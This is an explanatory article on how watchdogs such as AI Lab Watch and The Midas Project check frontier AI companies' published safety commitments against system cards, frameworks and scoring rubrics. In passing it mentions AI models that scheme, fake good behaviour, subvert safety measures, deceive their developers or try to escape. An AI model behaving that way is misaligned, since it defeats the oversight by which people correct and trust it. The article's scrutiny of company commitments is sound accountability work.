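# How independent watchdogs use public documents to check AI companies' safety promises

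## What the companies promised, and who checks from outside

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023 these companies have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, report the results, and hold back any model whose risks they cannot reduce far enough. For most of that time the promises were voluntary, and each company judged for itself whether it had kept them. A few watchdogs independent of both the companies and governments have tried to check. They cannot see internal records or test unreleased models, so they compare what a company publishes with what it promised.

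Watchdogs check commitments, which are public statements by a company that it will do, or refrain from doing, something an outsider can identify. A statement that the company will publish a test report with each major model qualifies, but a general assurance that it takes safety seriously does not.

### Three layers of promise

Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* dates the earliest promises to 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. That September the White House secured the same promises from eight more companies, including Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and Scale AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

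The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) lists eight commitments. They range from red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find out how it fails) and protecting the model's weights from theft to supporting work on climate change and cancer. Outsiders can check some much more fully than others. In the sixth, which matters most to watchdogs, the companies promise to publish a report with every significant new public release that the commitments cover, giving the safety evaluations they ran, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Companies usually publish this material as a system card, which some call a model card. Most of what outsiders know about how a particular model was tested comes from this card.

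A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what it does when a test shows danger. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that it introduced the idea in 2023 and that the first such policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, appeared that September. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

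Most frameworks center on a conditional rule that if a model can do X, the company will do Y. OpenAI's framework for biology and chemistry, as METR reproduces it, roughly defines a model's ability as "High" if the model could give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A second level, "Critical", covers, among other things, a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI promises protective measures during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Each level is a capability threshold, the point at which a model's dangerous abilities require stronger protection under the framework, and the required measures are safeguards.

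OpenAI's own staff decide whether a model has crossed the line and whether the safeguards suffice. The other developers have similar arrangements. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published in the Midas Project's newsletter, Gallagher grants that there was a reasonable case for this approach because the companies understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep pace. But a company that writes its own rules and judges its own compliance is under commercial pressure at both steps, and Gallagher argues that the arrangement is already breaking down.

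Not every framework contains a rule of this kind. METR counted twelve published frameworks in the December 2025 edition of its survey. It found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The frameworks from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have no capability thresholds, so a watchdog cannot check whether those companies crossed one and failed to act.

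The last set of promises dates from 21 May 2024, when the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, lists sixteen signatories. Nine had already made the White House commitments: the seven companies of July 2023, plus Cohere and IBM. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI, G42, Naver, Zhipu, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute. All sixteen promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. In the extreme case, the signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not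 keep its risks below the thresholds.

The Seoul text also repeats the substance of all eight White House promises, so a company such as OpenAI or Google has made some of the same promises twice. The new part was that sixteen companies told two governments they would write a safety framework by a set date. Before then, each company had decided for itself whether to write one.

The UK government updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025 to add more organisations, and METR counts four later signatories. The index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead of publishing a framework, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

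Part of this has had legal force since January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) began requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman launched the website AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024, three weeks before the AI Seoul Summit. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), he described the project as unincorporated, unfunded, unaffiliated with any organisation, and "just me". He listed what he thought frontier developers should do for safety and graded several companies on how much of it they were doing.

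By July 2025, the scorecard on AI Lab Watch covered seven companies in seven weighted categories. Risk assessment counted for 27% of the overall score, and preparing for models that scheme, meaning they fake good behaviour and subvert safety measures to gain power, counted for 21%. Anthropic scored highest, at 27%, followed by Google DeepMind at 21% and OpenAI at 17%. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek each scored 5% or less. Stein-Perlman measured the companies against his own view of what safety demands, so a low score is not evidence of a broken promise. He called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words more than the numbers.

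Alongside the scorecard, Stein-Perlman kept a list of what the companies had promised, a page on what he called their "integrity incidents", and a running criticism of their test reports. These are the parts of his work that bear most directly on commitments. The home page openly introduces him as someone worried that powerful future AIs will cause an existential catastrophe, and he tended to judge quickly and harshly. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, and within a day he had posted a response calling it weak and unambitious.

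His last article for the project, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), shows how easily a watchdog who relies on public information can go beyond it. He writes that the article is "all based on public information", but in the next sentence he gives his impression that the companies oppose regulation even more in private than in public. Readers can check the public positions against the letters and filings, but they have to take his word for the impression.

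In September 2025 Stein-Perlman announced on the site that he was no longer maintaining it, though he might return or hand it to someone else. The newsletter had published twenty issues, according to Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*. He had no other staff, so the scores were no longer updated and don't cover any model released since.

### The Midas Project

The second watchdog, The Midas Project, is a campaign group that Tyler Johnston introduced on 13 June 2024 in a post titled *Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024). Johnston had worked at The Humane League and the Good Food Institute, and he took the plan from animal welfare campaigns. Those campaigns had pushed nearly all large American food companies to promise cage-free eggs by threatening to expose the ones that fell short of their customers' expectations. The Midas Project set out to use the same approach on AI companies. It began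 with a small one, Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin and had published no safety policy that the group could find. When readers asked why he had not picked one of the largest companies, Johnston answered that the resources needed to win a campaign probably grow with the size of the target.

In a funding appeal written in late 2024, The Midas Project reported that it had spent less than $25,000 since the summer, with help from volunteers, and had about $50,000 in the bank. Johnston was its only full-time employee. Its largest institutional grant had been $31,000, and he had heard that some institutional funders found the work too adversarial to support, given the legal and reputational risk. He also acknowledged that the group had no strong record of changing how AI companies govern themselves. It had asked Cognition for tests of dangerous capabilities, but the campaign had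 so far produced only an acceptable use policy.

The group's later work turned more towards checking documents, though it continued campaigning. Its Seoul Tracker grades the signatories of the Seoul commitments on five components of their promise. Announcing the tracker on 19 February 2025, about a week after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) concluded that, by its own grading, most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had fallen short on at least part of what they had signed. The Watchtower, which grew out of an early tool for monitoring changes, is a dashboard where the group logs edits to the companies' safety policies and what it regards as violations of them. For The OpenAI Files, the group compiled concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture from press reports and insider accounts. Much of it therefore rests on what people have said about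 the company, and readers cannot test it as they can a claim about two versions of a policy.

The Midas Project describes its attitude as pro-technology on its home page. Johnston has also volunteered for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, and sat on its board. The two are compatible, but his involvement with PauseAI is a better indication of the group's sympathies. The Midas Project refuses contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leaders. This avoids an obvious conflict of interest, but a group that raises funds as a watchdog still has reason to find things to criticize. The work has also brought legal trouble. Johnston discusses the subpoena that OpenAI served on his group in *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview.

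### Working from documents alone

These watchdogs share a method that could fairly be called document forensics. They draw conclusions only from what companies publish, when they publish it and how it changes. The evidence might be a sentence in a policy, the date on a system card, or a paragraph removed between March and April. Academics have used a version of this method too. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies only on behaviour they had publicly disclosed.

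In September 2026, for example, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI's policy document under that law, the Frontier Governance Framework published in May, provides for a risk tier from one to three for each new model in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project read the system cards of the next three major releases and found no tiers in any of them. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance, and that its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had evaluated the models, remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control.

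The method is attractive because anyone with an internet connection can check whether a system card includes a tier. Neither watchdog is neutral, but readers don't have to trust either of them to make that check. It is harder to tell what a missing tier means, because OpenAI may have assigned one without publishing it there. A watchdog can also ask whether the omission breaks the law, but it can't settle that question.

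A checker usually starts by listing the commitments in a form that allows a definite answer, then scores each one against public evidence and keeps dated copies of the policies so that later edits can be detected. When a new model appears, the checker looks for the promised report, compares it with the policy, and assesses whether the tests it describes support the company's claim that the model is safe. The checker then gives the company a chance to respond and decides whether the finding is solid enough to take to the press or a regulator.

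## Listing the promises so that each can be checked

To show that a company broke a promise, a watchdog needs a written record of what the company promised. A usable entry gives the promise's exact wording, the document it comes from, the document's date and the models the promise covers. Without those details, the company can reply that it never made the promise or that the promise was about a different kind of model.

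Stein-Perlman kept such a list on AI Lab Watch. In the post announcing it, he called it the best of the site's resources. He included commitments relevant to AI safety and extreme risks, along with others he found notable, and asked readers to tell him what he had missed. He also quoted restrictions on the commitments, such as the sentence in the White House commitments that limits which models they cover.

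The page had no connection to the site's scorecard. Stein-Perlman gave no reason for this in the post, but if he had merged the two, readers could not have distinguished what he thought companies should do from what they had agreed to do.

He also named some good commitments that no company had made at the time. None had promised to stop deploying a model that had demonstrably tried to escape, made a concrete promise about using external auditors, or ruled out non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company. Until a company makes such a promise, a watchdog can campaign for it but can't accuse the company of breaking it.

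### Finding the original text

News stories and government summaries help a checker find a promise, but the wording has to come from the document itself. Companies sometimes keep their own lists. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page points to the Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct and a Seoul business pledge. Anthropic also explains there that one of its documents, the FCF, is its compliance framework for SB 53, the California law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The same sentence could have different legal consequences in different documents, so each entry has to name the document it comes from.

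Watchdogs also need to be careful when working from copies. AGORA warns that its copy of the Seoul text is unofficial, dates from 22 September 2024 and may lack footnotes.

What the White House commitments require can depend on the version. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the July text, applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and includes GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among its examples of that frontier. The September text replaced the industry frontier with the most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment. If a company whose best model trails GPT-4 releases a better one that still trails GPT-4, it owes no safety report under the July wording, but it does under the September wording if the release is significant. For the leading company, the two versions have much the same effect. CNAS (2023),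 a Washington think tank, pointed out the July limit three days after the announcement.

The September text is looser in other places. In July the companies promised to give significant attention to a list of dangers when attacking their own models, including biological risks and self-replication. The September version adds "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". It also makes sharing safety information subject to privacy law and contractual obligations. A checker therefore has to record which text each company signed, because an entry reading "White House commitments, 2023" would be wrong for some of them.

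In both versions, the companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. SB 53 covers some of the same issues, so a company might argue that part of its 2023 promise has lapsed. Neither version makes clear who would decide whether it has.

Dates also matter because companies change their policies. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Someone reading only the current policies might never learn what the earlier promises were. A checker working from an undated list could accuse a company of breaking a promise that it had openly withdrawn. Withdrawing a promise may deserve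 criticism, but it is not the same as breaking one.

### Commitments, intentions and recommendations

Much of what looks like a promise in a safety framework is only a statement of intent or a recommendation. When Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework in early 2025, Stein-Perlman called it "not very commitment-y" and quoted the sentences that bothered him. The company wrote that it would "intend to evaluate" its most powerful models regularly, but it gave no interval. It would "aim to share information" with governments if it judged that a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Its security levels were "recommended" and open to adjustment. If Google DeepMind did none of this, an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken a commitment.

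Stein-Perlman thought the deployment part of the framework might be firmer. A single document can mix real commitments with hopes and advice, so a checker should sort a policy's sentences one by one.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that most use vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. It is often unclear who makes the final decision. The companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. Stelling and colleagues conclude that this vagueness makes it hard to determine whether a company has kept its commitments.

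Stelling and colleagues reasonably allow that this discretion may be pragmatic. The companies are writing rules for models that don't exist yet, and a very specific promise could turn out to require the wrong measure. But the law now also gives companies a self-interested reason to stay vague. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company is less exposed to a fine if it writes that it "may consider" a measure than if it writes that it "will" take it.

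The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates the safeguards Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it plans to do itself. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on many developers. Under the earlier policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, Anthropic was required to have certain safeguards at each capability level and had committed to pause. Stein-Perlman had urged companies to distinguish plans from binding commitments, and the new layout makes that easier. A checker also has fewer commitments to list, because Anthropic has not promised to follow the industry recommendations alone.

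### Taking the Seoul text apart

Once a checker has found a real commitment, they split it into separate duties. Companies and governments often put several duties in one paragraph, and a company can perform some of them while neglecting the rest. For each duty, the checker records who must act, what they must do, what triggers the duty, when it is due, and what evidence would show that they did it.

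The second numbered paragraph of the Seoul commitments, on thresholds for intolerable risk, is a good one to practise on. The actor throughout is each signatory, for its own frontier models. The paragraph sets no deadline, but the frameworks were due by the Paris summit, so it's reasonable to expect the thresholds by then. The paragraph breaks into seven claims.

| Claim | When it applies | Evidence that would show it | Can outsiders check it? |
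|---|---|---|---|
| Set out thresholds for intolerable risk | By the Paris summit | The published framework | Yes |
| Assess whether a model has breached a threshold | For each frontier model | A system card with a result for each threshold | Only as far as the company reports it |
| Monitor how close a model is to a breach | For each frontier model, continuously | Test results set against the threshold | Only as far as the company reports it |
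| Define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate" | While setting the thresholds | A statement of who gave input | Only if the company or the adviser discloses it |
| Align thresholds with relevant international agreements | While setting the thresholds | The framework read beside the agreements | Partly, since the text names no agreements |
| Explain how the company decided on the thresholds | When it publishes them | The explanation | Yes |
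| Give specific examples of intolerable situations | When it publishes the thresholds | The examples | Yes |

An outsider can check three of the seven promises by reading one document. However, two of the easiest promises to check are also among the more weakly worded. The companies said they "will" set out thresholds and assess models against them, but they said only that the thresholds "should" come with an explanation and examples. A company that left out its examples could reply that it had never strictly promised any.

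An eighth claim is easy to miss among the definitions at the end: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A checker can test this by reading a threshold and asking what result would count as crossing it. Many thresholds would do badly on this test, since Stelling and colleagues found that companies often define the risk they will accept with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and no measurable condition.

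Other paragraphs are harder to split into separate promises. In the first paragraph, the companies promise to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. "As appropriate" applies only to training, so the promise to assess a model before deployment has no exception. But the paragraph does not require a company to publish the assessment before deployment. A system card published weeks after a launch might describe tests done before it, so a checker would need the dates of the tests as well as the date of the card.

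It isn't obvious what evidence would count for the training part. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests what a company could disclose before a training run, including the expected start and end dates, the computing power, a description of the training data, the ability the company expects the model to reach, and whether that would approach a threshold. The list also covers how the company will monitor risks during training. But the proposal lets companies share some of this only with trusted partners, in which case only those partners could check the claim.

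The fourth paragraph contains the strongest promise in the text, to give up a model altogether if its risks can't be kept below the thresholds. An outsider can check whether a company has written down a process for this, but it is much harder to check whether the company has followed it. If a company canceled a model for this reason, the public might never find out, because the model would not have been released.

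The opening passage has a more useful promise, which is that a company will be transparent about changes to its approach, "including their reasons, through public updates". Anyone can see whether a framework has changed and whether the company has published its reasons, so a checker can test this promise against every later edit.

Two other phrases limit what a watchdog can prove with any entry on this list. The companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company could use that exception to withhold the evidence for nearly every other claim. The companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models. A company could keep this promise by saying that it consults no outsiders,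 but not by saying nothing.

The five components in The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker are quicker to read than a full breakdown, but they can make it harder to see where a company fell short. For example, The Midas Project announced that ten of the sixteen signatories had failed to fulfil "every component", but a company on that list might have missed one component or all five.

### Which models, and which releases

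A promise can state an action clearly and still not apply, because the model or release falls outside its scope. In 2025, OpenAI said it would not publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. This is a serious defence against a charge based on the White House text, because both versions of that text exclude models weaker overall than the company's own best. The Seoul text covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so it would probably exclude GPT-4.1 too. A checker could still question the comparison, since a model that does worse on many benchmarks is not necessarily less powerful overall. But a checker who listed the promise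 as "publish a report with every new model" would have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise it had not made.

The word "deployment" causes a similar problem. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework described deployment as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact", so a promise not to deploy a dangerous model still seemed to let OpenAI use it internally. Anthropic's policy at the time counted internal use as deployment. A list could therefore record the same promise for both companies, "will not deploy until safeguards are in place", even though only Anthropic's clearly covered internal use.

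The definition of a term can also determine when a promise is due. The White House companies set no deadline for the reports they promised. British lawmakers who complained about Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro asked the company to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible and to publish its evaluation reports on a set timeline, according to Fortune.

### Promises with a way out

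Some companies attach a condition that lets them abandon the promised action. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised that only a small number of experts would have access to its most dangerous models, with protections against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google set a broader condition in its framework of the same period, writing that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

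Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, objected to both as the Paris deadline arrived. He summed up Meta's condition as "We'll do this if it's in our interest, and we won't if it's not", and pointed out that companies decide everything else that way too. He asked whether a policy with such a disclaimer fulfils the Seoul commitment, since the Seoul text doesn't permit companies to abandon a promise because rivals are doing worse. He saw some value in companies stating their intentions publicly, because lawmakers might later write them into law, but he wanted companies to label them as intentions.

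Yet Stein-Perlman made a good case for conditional promises in his post on the commitments page. A company that doubts AI is dangerous can still promise to act if particular warning signs appear. Some measures would also be expensive for one company and achieve little unless its rivals adopted them too. For these, he wrote, a company should promise to act if it gets assurance that all the other frontier developers will do the same, and should explain how it could get that assurance.

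Google's disclaimer resembles this proposal but omits the details needed to check it. Google did not say which companies had to adopt similar protocols, how similar they had to be, or what it would do once they had. It wrote only that its own adoption "may depend" on theirs, so it could go ahead or hold back in almost any circumstances without contradicting itself. Stelling and colleagues also worry that, because several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, the whole industry could lower its standards together.

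A checker should ask whether an outsider could tell that the condition had been met. An outsider could verify "if every other signatory publishes a security standard" but not "commercially practicable", because only Meta knows what the protections would cost and how much it is willing to spend. Splitting Meta's sentence helps a little, since on a natural reading the condition applies only to the security protections, not to the limit on access. A checker should list the limit as a firm commitment and the protections as a conditional one, though outsiders would have difficulty verifying either.

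### A promise without a text

The worst mistake a watchdog can make when listing promises is to include one that no company made. The best-known possible example is the claim that AI companies had agreed to give the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to their models before release.

The claim goes back to the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that governments and AI companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute access before release, and that Anthropic had not yet done so. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, then told its newsletter readers that "these commitments have fallen through". By the time of the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*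 reported as fact that four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before deployment.

The official documents are much weaker. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the summit, says the companies and countries "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to collaborate. The accompanying press release adds that they agreed governments have a role in seeing that external testing happens. Readers who searched in 2024 for the supposed agreement found no sentence in which a company promised to hand over a model before release.

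The companies may have agreed to something aloud, since Sunak described an agreement and they didn't publicly contradict him. But they may have stayed quiet to avoid embarrassing a prime minister who had just hosted them, and even a real verbal promise might never have settled which models it covered or when access would begin. A careful checker would list this as an agreement that Sunak announced, note that no company text supports it, and not score any company against it. It's fair to criticise the companies for letting people believe in a promise they had not made, but that is a separate complaint. Blaming a company for breaking promises it never made also gives it less reason to be careful with the ones it did make.

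The question came up again in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, its Mythos 5.1 model to test before release. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who argued that a body relying on volunteers "has no teeth". It also notes that Anthropic had given the institute an earlier Mythos model in April, so this may have been a single decision and not a new policy. To call it a broken promise, a watchdog would have to find a sentence in which Anthropic promised the institute access. The Seoul text doesn't contain one. Under that text, companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their home governments, and Anthropic's home government is the United States, not Britain.

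## Scoring each promise against public evidence

For each promise on the list, a checker looks for evidence and records a verdict. They must decide which documents to accept, whether to give partial credit, whether some promises count more than others, and what to record when a company has published nothing. Careful checkers have made these choices differently and reached very different verdicts on the same company.

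### Turning a sentence into a point

Wang and colleagues produced the most detailed scores for the White House commitments. Their rubric divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording. They scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A company got 1 if its published documents showed that it had done what the excerpt describes, and 0 if they didn't.

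The promise about red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether the company attacks its own models, whether it brings in outside experts to do so, and whether the work covers every danger on the White House list. That list has five entries, ranging from biological, chemical and radiological risks to bias and discrimination. A company that had tested for only four would score zero on the third indicator, the same as one that had tested for none. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for covering all five.

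Wang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no scores can lose this kind of information, but they used them partly because a narrow question leaves the scorer less room for opinion. A "partial" verdict would give credit to the company that tested for four dangers, but also to a company that tested for one, and the scorers would have to agree on where partial credit starts.

Two of the four authors scored all 480 pairs independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and they matched on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The paper calls this substantial agreement, though companies earned roughly half the available points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would match about half the time. All four authors then discussed the other 117 pairs and agreed on a score for each. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. They also refined their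 criteria as disagreements came up, which is sensible but means they had not fixed all the rules before they saw the evidence. They published a justification for every score, so readers can see how they reached it.

They accepted as evidence only what a company had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They argue that this rule is fairer because each company controls its own score through what it publishes. They collected blog posts, system cards, research papers and safety frameworks by hand, then ran a query for every pair through Perplexity, an AI search engine, and reviewed the links it returned.

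The same rules let a company earn a point for a good step while doing something else that works against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they gave credit for constructive steps because the White House text doesn't define what protecting children requires. For indicators about a particular model, they looked only at the company's flagship, so a company that published a full safety report on its flagship and nothing on its other releases would lose no points.

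### Weights, and promises that do not apply

Each of the 30 indicators is worth one point. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for outsiders who find flaws have two, so reporting counts three and a half times as much. That ratio reflects the number of clauses the White House text has on each subject, which is a poor guide to the subject's importance. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, OpenAI's score would rise from 83% to 85%, Apple's would fall from 13% to 11%, and Microsoft would move ahead of Google.

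Promises that do not apply to a company distort the totals more. The commitment on watermarking covers AI-generated audio and images. According to the conference version of the paper by Wang and colleagues, eight of the sixteen companies make models that produce either. The other eight got the points because they had nothing to watermark. Fourteen companies received full marks, and the average was 92%. Apple makes such models and received none of the four points. If it made none, it would presumably have received all four, doubling its total from four to eight.

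The rubric seems to work the other way for the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues say this commitment makes little sense for signatories that largely do not develop models, yet most signatories got zero for it. A checker could avoid both problems by marking such promises "not applicable" and leaving them out of the total.

The results also differ between the two versions of the paper by Wang and colleagues, so anyone quoting them should check which version they come from. Both give OpenAI 83% and Apple 13%, but the average is 52% in the fuller version's abstract and 54% in the conference version's abstract. The conference version's results section has 53.3%. The figures for the security of model weights differ more. Both abstracts give an average of 17% with eleven companies at zero, including Palantir, a data analytics company. But the detailed tables in the fuller version give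 Palantir all three points, which leaves ten companies at zero and raises the average to 23%. The conference version gives the 23% average in its results but still counts eleven companies at zero. One of the two Palantir scores is wrong, but most signatories scored zero on this commitment either way.

The rankings just below OpenAI are also risky to quote. In the text of the fuller version, Anthropic and Microsoft tie with OpenAI at 83%, but in that version's table and in the conference version, Anthropic scores 80% and Microsoft 73%.

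### Keeping a promise and keeping it well

A company can publish the safety framework it promised but fill it with vague language. The checker then has to decide whether to score the company on publishing the framework, on its contents, or on both.

In its Seoul Tracker of February 2025, the Midas Project counted ten signatories that fell short on some component and also gave letter grades. The highest was Anthropic's B-, so even the companies that had done everything they promised in Seoul got no better. Six companies got an F. The group's main criticism of quality was that every company's thresholds, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, were vague and incomplete. It gave some credit to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

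Readers can check whether a framework exists, but they can only agree or disagree with a grade like B-. If a watchdog publishes only the letter grade, readers can't tell whether an F means that a company wrote nothing or that it wrote something poor. When Johnston released the tracker, he asked people not to take the grades too seriously, called them one opinionated view of the policies, and invited corrections. Even so, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cites the tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

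AI Lab Watch scored only quality. Stein-Perlman weighted each action on his list, and each category of actions, by how important he judged it to be. Some of these judgments were contested. One reader of the original 2024 scorecard objected that it seemed to penalize companies for releasing their model weights openly, which the reader did not think was clearly bad.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman replaced that scorecard with one he had rebuilt from scratch, which he stopped maintaining in September 2025. A reader liked the breakdown of each company's position but called it silly to put percentages on guesswork, and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. A score of 100% means that a company does everything on the list, but 37% has no such plain meaning because it depends on how much weight each action carries and how much credit the scorer gives for doing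 part of it.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any available substitute. His answer is probably right for readers who click through to the evidence behind a score, but it is less convincing for those who see only the total.

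The totals also don't show how companies differ by category. The planning category covers preparation for dangerous abilities arriving soon and for safety turning out to be hard. On the July 2025 copy of the scorecard, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek 0%.

### Three verdicts on OpenAI

OpenAI has kept its Seoul promise, scored 83% and scored 17%, depending on whose verdict a reader picks up.

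In Seoul, OpenAI promised to publish a safety framework, and METR lists its Preparedness Framework among those published under the commitments. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also recorded the framework as published, with implementation in progress. The Midas Project thought ten companies had fallen short but names only three of them, and OpenAI is not one of the three. OpenAI therefore kept its promise to publish, though this required little of it because it already had a framework when it signed.

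| Source of the verdict | What the verdict measures | Evidence | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's list of frameworks | Whether the company published a safety framework, as it promised in Seoul | The framework itself | Published |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether the company's documents show that it did what the White House text describes | Company documents up to the end of 2024 | 83% |
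| Stein-Perlman | How much the company does of what he thinks safety requires | Public information, weighted by his judgment | 17% (July 2025) |

The last two results seem to conflict because they rest on different standards. The clearest example is the security of model weights, which both schemes cover. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI two of three points for describing a secure research environment and controls on who can reach the weights. The third point, which OpenAI did not get, was for a program to detect insider threats. Stein-Perlman gave OpenAI 0% in his security category. His standard was preparing to protect weights and code, by the time AI massively speeds up research, against top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. OpenAI could have had all the controls it described and still been far from meeting that standard.

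OpenAI never promised the White House that it would meet that standard, so the 17% is no evidence that it broke a promise. But the 83% is only weak evidence that its precautions are adequate, because OpenAI could earn most of those points by publishing documents about fairly ordinary measures.

### What a zero means

In Wang and colleagues' scoring, a zero means that their search did not turn up enough published evidence from the company, either because the documents they found were too thin or because they found none. The company may still have acted on the promise.

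Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for encouraging outsiders to find flaws, citing its bug bounty program, which pays people who report security problems. But it did not specify that the program covered its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues withheld the point. Salesforce may already have been paying for reports about its AI, in which case one more sentence on its website saying so would have changed the score.

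Scoring silence as failure is easiest to justify where the company promised to publish. In the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, the companies commit to "demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework". A company with no published framework by the deadline has broken that part of its promise, whatever it does in private. The sixth White House commitment, on public reporting, is also a promise to publish. Seven of the 30 indicators come from it, and a zero on any of those comes close to showing a broken promise.

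One of the seven is whether the company reported its safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues gave that point to only five companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This result is arguably more damaging than the low scores for model weight security, which the abstract highlights, because in this case the companies had promised to publish. But some of the other eleven may not have owed a report, since the promise covers only significant releases above a certain level of ability, and they may not have released any such model.

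For the remaining 23 indicators, silence is much weaker evidence. The companies promised to protect their model weights, for example, but not to describe the protections, and a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a company may lack the authority to reveal what it has shared with a government or another company.

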